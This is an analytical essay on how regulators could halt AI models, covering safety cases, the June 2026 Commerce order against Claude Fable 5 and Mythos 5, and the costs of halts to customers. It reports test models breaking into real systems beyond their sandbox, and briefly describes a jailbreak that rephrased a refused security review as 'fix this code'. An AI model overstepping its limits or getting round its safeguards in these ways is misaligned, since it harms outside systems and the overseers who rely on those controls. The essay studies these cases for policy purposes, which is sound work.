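In its reviews, METR has mostly accepted Anthropic's conclusions but criticised the reasoning. Anthropic argued in its February 2026 risk report that there was very little danger of a catastrophe from its models automating research. METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion but found that the report's evidence did not establish it.

In October, METR's Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reached a similar verdict on the August report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and less because of the safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. They described their review as relatively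 lightweight and based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the report.

If METR is right, the safety case will weaken as the models become more capable, even if nothing else goes wrong. A nuclear operator whose safety case relied on a reactor being too small to do much damage would need a new argument before building a bigger one. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) raised a related doubt. It agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

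Two assumptions about safeguards had already proved false. Anthropic had told its models during cybersecurity tests that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration gave them access, and they broke into real systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company searched about 141,000 test records but missed a set of them, and in August found a fourth incident that dated from January. The company then widened the search to 481 million records and found no others as severe. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic cited the incidents when it raised its rating of the misalignment risk from "very low" to "low".

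The other false premise concerned the filters Anthropic uses to block requests that could help someone build a biological weapon. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the filters did not run from May 2025 to April 2026 on Anthropic's human feedback platforms, where people assess the models' answers. About 50,000 people had access to the platforms. Under a rule like ONR's, which forbids operation unless safety devices are working, Anthropic would have had to halt the platforms until it connected the filters. That would have delayed some of its own work without taking a service away from any hospital.

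### Customers when a safety case fails

Anthropic's August report has headings on threats, safeguards, monitoring and the limits of its evidence, but no heading in its long section on misalignment covers customers who would lose a model if one of the eight claims proved false. METR's reviews assess whether Anthropic has rated the risk correctly, not how losing a model would affect customers.

It is also unclear what would happen to the model. Anthropic wrote the reports under its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of safety rules it imposes on itself. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by the blogger thezvi, calls the current version "a plan of action, not a set of commitments" because the company can change it at any time. Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, complained that it had abandoned its commitment to slow down or stop if it could not show that the risk was acceptable.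 Thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the change as necessary for flexibility. Amodei has also argued that governments should have the power to block model releases.

Nuclear safety cases do not deal with electricity customers either. The British licence conditions define safety as the safety of people on or off the site, and none of them requires an operator to keep supplying electricity. They can omit this because other power stations and the grid operator make up the lost supply when a reactor stops, but no one is responsible for doing the same when a hospital loses its AI model.

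A nuclear operator has to plan for the heat that remains after shutdown because it can hurt people. By the same definition of safety, if stopping a booking or triage model can hurt patients, the stop is itself a hazard, and the provider's safety case ought to cover it. The safety case would list which customers could be harmed, how quickly, and what they would use instead. The provider would need to get much of this information from the hospitals and update it as they closed telephone desks or bought second systems.

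### Where AI differs from a chemical plant

A provider can replace a hosted model's filters or instructions overnight and release a new model every few months, whereas a tank may stay the same for years. Under the new policy, Anthropic produces risk reports every three to six months, so it could release and retire a model between two reports. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR estimated that the capabilities of Anthropic's models were advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, although with a wide margin of error.

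Nuclear regulation has a partial answer to this. ONR's conditions require operators to classify each modification by its importance for safety, and ONR can require its consent before an important one moves to the next stage. Under a similar rule, an AI provider could change the wording of a greeting without approval but would need fresh evidence before giving a model access to patients' calendars. However, a small change to a model can have effects that its developers do not foresee, so they may put it in the wrong class, as happened in aviation with MCAS. METR (2026) thinks periodic assessments of a whole company are more promising than assessing each model on its release. It tried this approach with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

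A company-wide assessment may work for dangers that arise inside a developer, but it is less useful to a hospital that needs to know whether a particular model will book scans safely in the hospital's calendar. Offshore regulations can list the accidents a platform might suffer, but the provider of a general-purpose model will never have a complete list of the model's uses, which range from drafting a sermon to calculating a drug dose.

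One way round this is to write a separate safety case for each use. *AI Deployment Authorisation* (Saparning, 2026) proposes digital certificates that each cover a particular model, its data, permitted actions, human supervisors and intended use. The system would have to reach a minimum score on each of five measures, including control and the quality of its records. A regulator could revoke the certificate after a serious incident. The hospital could lose its certificate while a shop using the same model carried on, although a fault in the model itself would still affect both. Saparning has not shown that anyone can score these qualities reliably, and checking every use would take far more inspectors than checking a few large developers.

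A safety case for one use can at least rely on limits outside the model, which are the nearest equivalent to the tank's relief valve. The hospital could program its calendar so that neither people nor the model can cancel a scan until a new slot is confirmed. The hospital can test that rule itself, and it still holds if the provider changes the model. The rule would not have stopped the leak of patients' details, but a program that sent the model only the details of the patient who was writing might have.

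Most evidence about the model remains with the company that makes it. ONR also depends heavily on documents that operators write, but it can demand copies and, after consulting the operator, require specific tests. Operators must keep required records for 30 years. METR, by contrast, had only the access that Anthropic agreed to. For the October review, Anthropic could veto publication or redact any passage, though it made no redactions. For the November review, it could redact non-public information, and METR could disclose whether that information had mattered to its findings. The published study of how fast Anthropic was progressing omits some of the findings that most influenced METR's conclusions about risk, because Anthropic redacted them.

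Some secrecy is reasonable, since details of a monitoring system could help someone evade it. But a regulator can read secret evidence without publishing it, as nuclear inspectors do. METR expects different terms for future reviews, after Anthropic announced new arrangements for independent evaluators. Anthropic would still have to agree to those terms, and METR could not order a shutdown if it found that the safety case had failed.

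## Whether a stop order reaches the right system and users

The US Commerce Department can force Anthropic to withdraw a model, which METR cannot do. The department's June 2026 order shows how hard it is to make a stop order reach the right system and users.

A stop order's reach is how closely its effect matches the systems and users that the authority wanted to stop. An order stops too much if it cuts off people or functions unrelated to the danger, and too little if the dangerous system, or one just like it, keeps running elsewhere.

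A single order can miss some of the systems it is meant to stop and also cut off customers it has no reason to stop. Suppose that 40 hospitals use a booking model that leaks patients' details. Thirty buy it directly from the provider, which has 2,000 direct customers, and ten get it from a cloud company that runs its own copy. If the regulator orders the provider to switch the model off, the ten hospitals using the cloud copy will keep leaking patients' details, while 1,970 customers that had no leak will lose the service. To judge the order, a regulator needs to know both that it reached 75 per cent of the hospitals with leaks and that those hospitals were only 1.5 per cent of the customers it cut off.

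### The order of 12 June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both use the same underlying model, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). Mythos has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for defending computer systems. Anthropic released Fable to the public with much stronger safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block the dangerous ones.

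Officials already doubted that Anthropic could control who had access to Mythos. Some weeks earlier they had approved a list of 111 organisations, then learned that roughly 50 more had access, according to *How Anthropic lost the White House's trust*, a Washington Post story published in The Spokesman-Review. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that they suspected of ties to China. Anthropic quickly revoked that company's access, and the other partners kept theirs. Officials claimed that Anthropic had withheld the company's name, which a person close to Anthropic denied.

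On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly warned the White House that users could get round Fable's safeguards. Amazon is a large investor in Anthropic. The next day, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had three calls with senior officials who wanted him to withdraw Fable voluntarily, and he told them that the problem was narrow, according to Politico's account, retold in Hindustan Times' *90-min ultimatum, tense calls, wellness retreat*. NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act* reports that the White House then gave the company 90 minutes to take its models down.

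The order arrived at 5.21 that afternoon. The Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, required Anthropic to get a licence before giving either model to any "foreign person" anywhere, including foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. He threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg story in News Times. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality as they logged in, so it turned both models off for everyone that night.

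| From | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | The public | Project Glasswing partners |
| 12 June | No customer | No customer |
| 26 June | No customer | US organisations on an approved list |
| 1 July | The public | The same organisations, while Anthropic sought approval for others |

Bove's *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026) reports that the approved list covered more than 100 companies and federal agencies. Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He lifted the controls on 30 June.

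Fable returned with a new classifier, which Anthropic trained in consultation with the government. The classifier blocks more than 99 per cent of attempts to use the technique that worried officials. When it blocks a request, it notifies the user and passes the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. It also blocks more harmless coding requests than before, but it is still far narrower than the order because it leaves the rest of the service running. Anthropic had it ready within eighteen days, so a narrow stop was possible, though probably not on the evening of 12 June.

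### Two accounts of the danger

Lutnick's letter did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) sets out the fullest public defence, which came from David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser. Sacks said a trusted partner of both sides had demonstrated a jailbreak, a way of getting past a model's safeguards, that made a cyber weapon operable. He said the administration asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau in charge of export controls, later told a House committee that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks (S&P Global, 2026).

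The dispute began with a report by Amazon researchers, who had prompted Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic says it tried the same tasks on weaker models, and that Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities. It says every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the demonstration code.

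Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security, read the Amazon paper and described its method in remarks quoted by thezvi in *The Once And Future Fable #3*. The researchers gave the models code with known flaws and code with planted flaws, and asked for a security review. Fable refused. They then asked it to "fix this code" and manually turned its repairs into scripts that test whether the repairs work. Moussouris thought this should never have led to export controls.

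The comparison with other models is good evidence that the technique gave attackers nothing new, because anyone with the report and access to those models could check it. However, Anthropic ran the comparison in its own defence and, according to CEPA, a Washington think tank, also gave Moussouris the paper. The comparison covers only one technique, so it isn't evidence that others would fail. It also doesn't address the officials' older complaint about who had received Mythos. Thezvi agrees with Moussouris about the technique but still thinks Anthropic should have taken Fable down when the White House asked.

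Whether the order stopped too much or too little depends on what the government was trying to stop:

- If the target was foreign users, as the letter stated, the order stopped too much, since every American lost access too.
- If the target was the weakness in Fable, removing it from everybody was roughly what officials had asked for earlier that day. Mythos went too, although its partners were using it to defend their systems. Had Anthropic been able to sort users by nationality, Americans could have gone on using the jailbreak.
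- If the target was AI help with finding such flaws, the order stopped too little. Other models could do the same work, and an official told the Post that the administration did not intend to act against them.

### Why Anthropic could not sort its users

A provider usually sees an account, a means of payment and an internet address, none of which shows the user's nationality. A Canadian engineer in Seattle looks the same to the provider as an American colleague. When a hospital's program sends a patient's message, the provider sees the hospital's key but not the patient's nationality. Ansari found that the large providers can already identify accounts, set permissions for each organisation and limit the regions where a model runs. Anthropic collects identity documents only in certain circumstances.

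Lutnick's letter of 26 June avoided the problem by naming organisations, which Anthropic could match to its accounts. It also let those organisations' foreign employees use the service, so nobody had to check citizenship. Access became narrower and more accurate because the rule now relied on information Anthropic had.

A future order to cut off users by nationality might work if companies prepared for it. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls for establishing users' nationality. For a public chatbot, such controls could mean asking hundreds of millions of people for identity documents in case the government later orders the company to exclude some of them.

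### The disputed legal basis

The Commerce Department stopped the models with an "is informed" letter, a notice telling one company that it now needs a licence for particular exports. These letters are not published and take effect without public consultation. Commerce has used them fairly often to control sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China, but never so broadly, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. Kessler told the House committee that Commerce can send them without the agreement of the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications.

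Lutnick cited two legal grounds. One is a 2018 law that allows temporary controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a rule against exports that could end up with the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) examines both grounds and finds no precedent for using them to require a licence for every foreign person in the world.

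The larger dispute is whether access to a hosted model counts as an export when the weights never leave the provider's servers. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security took the position that remote use of cloud software is not an export. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to bring remote access to controlled technology under export law, which suggests that existing law did not already cover it.

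Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers whether Commerce could treat access to a model as an export. Under the export rules, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country. Commerce could argue that access amounts to a release because users could distill the model, sending it huge numbers of questions and training another model on the answers. But the rules do not treat giving a foreigner a finished program as a release, even though an expert could laboriously reconstruct the source code from it. It is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should count for more.

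Rozenshtein offers Commerce a narrower argument. The rules define technology as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, so an answer that helped someone build a cyber weapon might be an export. That would justify blocking dangerous answers, but it would justify blocking the whole model only if the provider's filters did not work, which the two sides disputed. The weights are the clearest case of controlled technology, but an order limited to them would have affected only Anthropic's foreign staff, including researchers who might have fixed the weakness, and not ordinary users.

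The argument against treating access as an export looks stronger, but the government did not have to win that dispute, because Anthropic complied within hours. One of its customers, Legion LegalTech, sued on 23 June, and a week later Lutnick lifted the controls that Legion wanted the court to set aside. Kessler told Congress in July that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal".

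Export law also made the order poorly targeted. It classifies transactions by item, destination, end use and the recipient's nationality, so the department's order excluded foreigners even though the department was concerned about a jailbreak that anyone could use. The AI Kill Switch Act, by contrast, would let the government suspend particular accounts or patterns of use.

### What customers lost

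Legion, a San Jose company with some developers in Canada, makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers. CNA's *Legal tech firm sues US over order limiting foreign access* reports that the company called its harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential". Legion said it had lost the tool at the centre of its development "instantaneously", according to its complaint, quoted in Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models*.

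Legion had a reason to describe its loss in strong terms, because it planned to ask the court for a preliminary order, which courts grant to prevent irreparable harm. Its software also existed before Fable did. Michael Semick, who was using Fable to build marketing software in Seattle, switched to other models and told the Post that the loss would slow his business down but not stop it.

Security teams may have lost more. According to a consultant quoted by thezvi, the halt cut short companies' use of Mythos to look for vulnerabilities and test their defences. Axios reports that the halt also weakened allied countries' cyber capabilities. Neither account includes a measured loss, such as an unrepaired flaw or a successful attack.

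Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that government actions could reduce its revenue and disrupt its business, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). A provider that expects stop orders has a reason to build ways of complying that affect fewer systems and users.

The case is weak evidence about dependence, because both models were three days old. Anthropic said it had deployed Fable to hundreds of millions of people, but that figure counts everyone who had access, and few can have built anything essential on it between Tuesday and Friday. Many were trying it out under subscriptions that included it at no extra charge until 22 June, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5*. Every other Claude model kept running, including Opus 4.8, which was only weeks old, cost half as much, and could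 replace Fable in most of the work people had been doing the week before. Fable's users were therefore more like the 500 people trying out a bill-paying app than Wirecard's cardholders. A halt of all Claude models, or of one that customers had used for a year, would have been a much harder test.

The June order shows that a government can make a provider turn off a hosted model worldwide in an evening. The order went to one company, which controlled the system and obeyed. For other parts of the chain, a regulator has to find out who can carry out the halt and then check that they have done so.

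### Providers

The provider of a hosted model can usually act fastest, and it can take narrower measures than a global shutdown. Ansari found that Anthropic's staff can slow, suspend or end a single customer's access under the company's usage policy. Providers also routinely retire old model versions.

It is hard to check that a provider has halted a model. An inspector could open an ordinary account and send the model a request, but a refusal would show only that her account is blocked. Other customers might still get answers. She could also ask for usage records, which providers keep for every request because they bill by the amount of text. If recorded use of the model falls to zero when the halt takes effect and stays there, that is better evidence, but it comes from the company under investigation.

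The records would not help if the provider kept running the same model under another name. Ansari assessed three techniques for proving which model produced an answer. The most mature runs the model in a sealed part of the hardware that certifies what software is inside. Cloud companies rent out such hardware, but none of the four major AI services he studied offered this proof with a model's answers. He expects that to take two or three years. The second technique, a mathematical proof of the computation, exists for small models but is far too slow for large ones. The third attaches a hardware-backed certificate to each answer, and nobody sells a service that does this.

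For now, a regulator who doubts a provider's word has to send people to examine its systems. They would also have to check use inside the company, which no outside test can detect. Lutnick's first letter, for example, barred Anthropic's foreign employees, but not its American ones, from using the models.

### Cloud companies

A halt needs the cooperation of any cloud company that runs its own copy of the model, as AWS does for Claude on Bedrock. The June letter went to Anthropic. An "is informed" letter notifies a particular company, so the department would probably need to write separately to any cloud company that refused to cooperate. Fable returned first to Anthropic's own platforms, on 1 July, and Anthropic promised to restore it on AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft's Foundry "as quickly as possible". A regulator who lifts an order should expect similar delays, so two hospitals that use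 the same model through different platforms could get it back on different days.

Compliance with a stop order is easier to verify when a model is sold through another company, because both companies keep records. If Anthropic reports no use of a model through AWS while AWS is still billing customers for it, one company's records are wrong.

However, AWS can send a request to whichever of several regions has room, so if a French regulator halted a model on servers in France, a French hospital's requests might go to Ireland. The regulator would have to define the halt by the customer's location and ask for records on that basis. Ansari warns that the records show the region the company routed a request to, not the physical machine that answered it.

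### Deployers and their users

An order to a deployer can be the most accurate kind, because a hospital can delete its API key in minutes without any other customer losing service. The power that the British government sought over essential organisations has this advantage. But the regulator first has to know who the deployers are. The provider can list its direct customers, but that list would not include a hospital that bought a booking tool from a software company.

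To verify the halt, the regulator could ask the provider whether any requests had used the hospital's API key since the order. Even if none had, another department may have its own account, or a different product in the building may use the same model under another brand. An inspector would have to ask each of the hospital's software suppliers which models it uses, much as the trade body wanted e-money firms to list every company that relied on them.

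Anyone who needs logs of what a customer used a model for should request them soon. OpenAI keeps its abuse-detection logs for 30 days by default, and approved customers can arrange for it to keep none. Google's standard period is 90 days. Billing records last longer but show only how much a customer used a model, not what for.

Suspending one user is even narrower, and the user can easily evade it by opening a new account. Ansari judged thirteen of his twenty techniques adequate against a user with few resources who is trying to evade the rules, six against a moderately capable one, and three against one with a state's resources. A ban on a careless receptionist will probably hold, but a foreign intelligence service can return under another company's name.

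### Foreign providers

A regulator may have nobody it can order to stop a service when the provider is abroad. The US government could withdraw Fable because its provider, Anthropic, is American. It could not have withdrawn Kimi in the same way because, as Elly Rostoum of CEPA points out, American export controls don't reach Chinese models.

The regulator has three main options. It can persuade or threaten the provider into blocking access from the country, which is how OpenAI came to block ChatGPT in Italy. It can order domestic customers to stop using the service. Or it can have network operators block the service's addresses. A provider's own block is the most accurate, because the company can shut out one country or one product. A network block may also block other services at the same address, and people can avoid it with a VPN.

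An inspector can check either kind of block by sending requests from ordinary connections inside the country. She will learn whether most people have lost access, but not how many have found a way around the block. To check whether customers have obeyed an order addressed to them, she would need the customers' records, because a foreign provider has no duty to show her its own.

The problem is worse if a foreign state runs the model itself. Ansari rated seventeen of his twenty techniques inadequate against a deployer with a state's resources, and the other three only partly effective. These ratings are his own judgement. A second researcher checked only a sample of his separate ratings of how ready the techniques are for use. The conclusion is still plausible, because a hostile state running its own servers would not cooperate.

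Customers who depend on a foreign provider can also lose service through a stop that their own government never ordered. A British hospital that had built on Fable would have lost it because of a letter from Washington, and no British official could have delayed the halt. Rostoum tells allied governments to expect more such stops. Shutting out foreigners may seem a narrow stop to an American regulator, but it cuts off British customers completely.

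### Copies of open weights

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, nobody can recall them. The developer and download sites can remove the files, and cloud companies can stop serving the model, which may cut off most of its users. Other copies will remain unless the people who have them delete them, and a regulator will not know who those people are.

A model on a private computer sends no requests to a provider and produces no bill, and Ansari finds that there is no shared system through which anyone could monitor such copies. Some networks split a single request among many computers in different countries, so no machine runs the whole model. Ansari concludes that governments would have to control the specialised processors that large models need instead. That gets harder as capable models become small enough to run on consumer machines.

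An order to delete a model can be effective enough against a fault even if some people ignore it, but it is much less effective against an attacker. Suppose 50,000 people hold copies of a model and 99 per cent obey the order. Any of the 500 remaining copies can be used to make 50,000 more in a few days. If the model was giving patients wrong drug doses, the order has still prevented most of the harm, because the hospitals that obeyed have stopped giving those doses. If the model can help somebody attack a power grid, the order has probably failed, because one of the 500 people who kept a copy may be the person it was meant to stop.

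A cybersecurity researcher notes in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) that attempts to limit exports of strong encryption software in the 1990s mostly failed. American export rules also exempt software that is already in wide circulation, so the law behind the June order would be poorly suited to published weights. A government that wants the power to stop a model therefore has to act before the developer publishes it. The US government's June framework for testing models before release could give it that chance, but only if the developer chooses to take part.

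### Tasks already under way

Stopping an AI model may not stop work already under way. A booking program, for example, could still carry out an instruction it received before the model stopped. AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, raise the same problem with every tool they use, such as a calendar, a database or a program that runs code.

Who can stop an agent's tool depends on where the tool runs. Ansari reports that OpenAI offers customers an isolated environment in which agents can run code and edit files. OpenAI may therefore be able to halt the tool as well as the model. Anthropic's tools for running commands and editing files run in an environment the customer supplies. If a government ordered a halt while a Claude agent was moving a hospital's patient records to a new system, Anthropic could stop the agent's next step, but only the hospital could stop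 a copying program the agent had already started.

Requests left waiting during a halt can also cause trouble, because many programs retry failed requests later. Suppose that 300 patients write to the hospital during an eighteen-day halt and the booking program queues their messages. When the model comes back, the program might process all 300 and cancel appointments that staff had since rearranged by telephone. The hospital would need to empty the queue, or have someone read it, before reconnecting.

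Providers can supply some of the evidence about unfinished work. Anthropic and Google sign some of their models' intermediate steps, which helps them recognise those steps and detect tampering when a customer's program sends them back. But an outside inspector cannot use these signatures to prove what an agent did.

The inspector would do better to count the booking changes the hospital's program had sent by the time of the halt, and to check how many it had completed, how many staff had reversed, and how many remained open. If the program had sent 1,200 changes, of which it had completed 1,150 and staff had reversed 38, 12 would remain open. Those 12 patients might have no appointment or two appointments, and someone would have to call them. The hospital can produce these figures in an hour if its program logs every change. Otherwise, staff will have to compare the calendar with the patients'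 messages one by one.

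## How customers come to depend on an AI service, and what a halt costs them

Phoning 12 patients about muddled appointments takes an hour or two. Running a hospital's bookings for weeks without the AI service could do far more harm. The harm depends on what the hospital loses each day without the service and on its substitution time, the time it needs to get an acceptable replacement running.

A customer depends heavily on a service only if a halt would cause large losses and the substitution time, meaning the time needed to replace the service, is long. A currency trader might lose thousands of pounds an hour without an AI model but have a rival's model running by lunchtime. An archive that uses AI to catalogue old photographs might need a year to replace it but lose almost nothing by waiting. The replacement can be something other than an AI model. If a hospital that books appointments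 through an AI service can reopen its telephone desk in a week, its substitution time is a week, even if new booking software would take six weeks.

### Adding up the loss

A simple formula combines the two quantities:

loss from a halt = loss per day × the shorter of the halt and the substitution time

The customer stops losing money when the service returns or the replacement works, whichever comes first.

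Suppose a regulator finds a fault in a model that 1,000 businesses use, and the provider needs 20 days to repair it. The regulator could halt the model for those 20 days or leave it running while the provider works. A halt would cost the customers this much:

| Customers | Loss per day, each | Substitution time | Days of loss | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 900 | £1,000 | 1 day | 1 | £0.9 million |
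| 90 | £10,000 | 14 days | 14 | £12.6 million |
| 10 | £100,000 | 180 days | 20 | £20 million |
| All 1,000 | | | | £33.5 million |

The last ten customers are 1 per cent of the total and bear 60 per cent of the loss. Spread over 20 days, £33.5 million is about £1.7 million a day. An immediate full stop is therefore worthwhile only if the faulty model would cause more than about £1.7 million of harm a day by continuing to run.

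That threshold depends on how long the halt lasts. On the first day, all 1,000 customers lose money, £2.8 million in total. From the fifteenth day, only ten still do, and the daily loss drops to £1 million. To be worthwhile, a one-day halt would have to prevent £2.8 million of harm, and a 180-day halt £193.5 million, or about £1.1 million a day.

In the example, the customers with the largest daily losses also take the longest to switch to a substitute. This is realistic, because a business that runs more of its work through a model loses more without it and has more to rebuild. If the last ten customers could switch in a day, the total would fall from £33.5 million to £14.5 million.

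### What the formula leaves out

The formula measures losses in pounds per day, but some of the most important losses are to people's health. If a hospital's triage model sometimes gives dangerous advice, and halting it would make every patient wait longer, the regulator has to compare the injuries caused by the advice with those caused by longer waits, and the formula can't make that comparison.

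The total also counts every pound the same, whoever loses it. In the example, each of the last ten customers loses £2 million, which a large bank could absorb, but some of the 900 small firms might not survive losing £1,000. The £500 in benefits that the single mother could not reach during the Wirecard freeze would add very little to a total like this one.

The substitution times assume that customers move one at a time. If a halt sends all 900 small customers to the same rival on the same morning, and the rival can set up only 100 accounts a day, they will wait five days on average, and their loss will rise from £0.9 million to £4.5 million. The rival's existing customers may also get slower service, but the total does not include any losses to them.

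Daily losses are rarely constant. The hospital would lose nothing over a weekend, and a payroll company might lose little until the end of the month. Staff can get better at working without the model, but work they postponed in the first week may become urgent in the third.

Customers also have to decide whether to switch without knowing how long the halt will last. Suppose one of the 90 medium-sized customers waits a week because the provider has promised a quick repair. Switching then takes another 14 days, and the halt ends before it is done, so the customer loses £200,000 instead of the £140,000 it would have lost by switching at once. But if the repair had taken only three days, switching at once would have meant paying for a replacement it hardly needed. The formula leaves out the cost of the replacement, and any further loss if the replacement is worse than the original.

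A regulator would have to get loss figures from customers, who have a reason to overstate them if they want the service back. Evidence from real interruptions can help her check those figures.

### How dependence builds up

Customers can become dependent without deciding to. The hospital lengthened its substitution time when it closed its telephone desk, though its managers probably weren't considering that effect. Substitution time can also lengthen when staff forget how to do a task or never learn it.

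*Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports a diary study in which ten heavy users of language models in South Korea did without them for four consecutive working days. Most were students, and the others included a software developer and an English teacher. Participants put some tasks off until the study was over, dropped others and lowered their standards for the rest. The teacher had to rearrange her schedule or work overtime because finding material took longer than she expected. One student said she would not have taken part if she had had a coding assignment due, since she had never done one without ChatGPT.

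These people knew that the models would be back in four days, so they could sensibly postpone work, which would have been riskier in a halt with no end date. They also had to give up every language model, so one participant who usually turned from ChatGPT to its rival Grok for a second view could not do so. The study therefore resembles a halt of all such services at once, and it probably overstates what people would lose if a regulator stopped just one. The researchers also chose heavy users, and ten people are too few to estimate an average loss. Some of the effects were welcome. Participants felt they understood their work better, and two found that colleagues could be more helpful than a model.

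The number of people who use an AI service is a poor guide to how many depend on it. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, names Claude as co-author on every commit (a saved set of changes to a program) it produces. *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) counted 7.8 million of these commits over 13 months on GitHub, the largest website for storing and sharing code. They came from 185,517 people, an average of 42 each. A halt of Claude would interrupt a great deal of programming, but a programmer who can switch to a rival's tool the same afternoon does not depend on Claude much, however often she uses it.

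The time a service saves can also be a misleading guide to what a halt would cost. *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (2026) found almost no relationship between how much time workers said generative AI saved them and how they said their output had changed (a correlation of 0.008). Thirty-six per cent of users thought their output had fallen. A worker who saves an hour a day and spends it on something else would miss the tool, but her employer might lose nothing if it stopped. The output figures are workers' own estimates, so they are not strong evidence that a halt would be harmless.

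### Italy's block of ChatGPT in 2023

The best evidence on a halt caused by a regulator comes from Italy. On 20 March 2023 OpenAI paused ChatGPT after discovering a flaw that exposed users' chat histories and personal information. Ten days later the Italian data protection authority ordered a temporary limit on the processing of Italians' personal data. OpenAI had 20 days to report what it had done, and faced a fine of up to €20 million or 4 per cent of its worldwide sales, according to Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*. OpenAI blocked visitors with Italian internet addresses on 31 March. ChatGPT returned on 28 April, after OpenAI had added an age check and a way to object to the use of personal data for training.

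The block was useful to researchers because it came without warning and applied only in Italy. Three papers on programmers all measure how activity on GitHub changed in Italy and subtract the change over the same days in countries that kept ChatGPT. This removes the effect of anything that affected all the countries equally.

*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023), written while Italy's block on ChatGPT was still in force, found that the output of Italian programmers fell by about half for two working days and then recovered. The study measured output by whether a programmer published a finished version of a program, which is rare. On a given day, about 2.4 per cent of the programmers who listed an employer did so, and the block cut that share by 1.2 percentage points. Broader measures of their activity did not change significantly, and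 programmers who listed no employer showed no effect.

Kreitmeir and Raschky later replaced this paper with a larger one, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), which compared more than 36,000 users in Italy, Austria, France and Spain over the four working days before the block and the four after. They found no significant overall change in output, although Italians became about a third less likely to close an "issue", a reported fault or request, on a given day. Less experienced programmers did better without ChatGPT. They were about 10 per cent more likely to produce something on the first two working days after the block, and the reviewers of their projects accepted more of their changes. The most likely explanation is that ChatGPT had been misleading them. In earlier research that the paper cites, 52 per cent of ChatGPT's answers to a set of programming questions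 were wrong, and readers missed the errors 39 per cent of the time. ChatGPT may also have been a distraction.

*Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) reached a different result by following 88,022 programmers in Italy, France and Portugal for longer, from eight weeks before the block to four weeks after it. Losing ChatGPT reduced programmers' output by 6.4 per cent and their use of new programming languages by 8.4 per cent. When it came back, they spent more time reviewing and discussing each other's work. The researchers argue that software goes through cycles of design, writing and testing, so a few days is too short a period to show the effect.

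The later papers also disagree about beginners. Bonabi and colleagues found that beginners lost the most output, while Kreitmeir and Raschky measured a gain, though it was already shrinking after the second day. Both could be right, since beginners may have gained briefly from working without bad answers and then run short of help. The 6.4 per cent figure is the better guide to a halt of several weeks. Because it is an average over all four weeks, it also casts doubt on the quick recovery in the 2023 paper.

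The 6.4 per cent fall in output understates what ChatGPT's users lost, because it covers all Italian programmers in the sample, including those who had never tried it. If a quarter of the programmers had been using it and the rest were unaffected, the users' output would have fallen by about 26 per cent.

Many Italians got around the block. Within days, there was a jump in Google searches for VPNs, which can make a user appear to be in another country, and in use of Tor, a network that conceals where its users are. Many companies forbid such tools on their networks, so people probably used them mostly at home. The substitution time was a few minutes for a self-employed programmer with a VPN, but it may have been four weeks for a bank employee.

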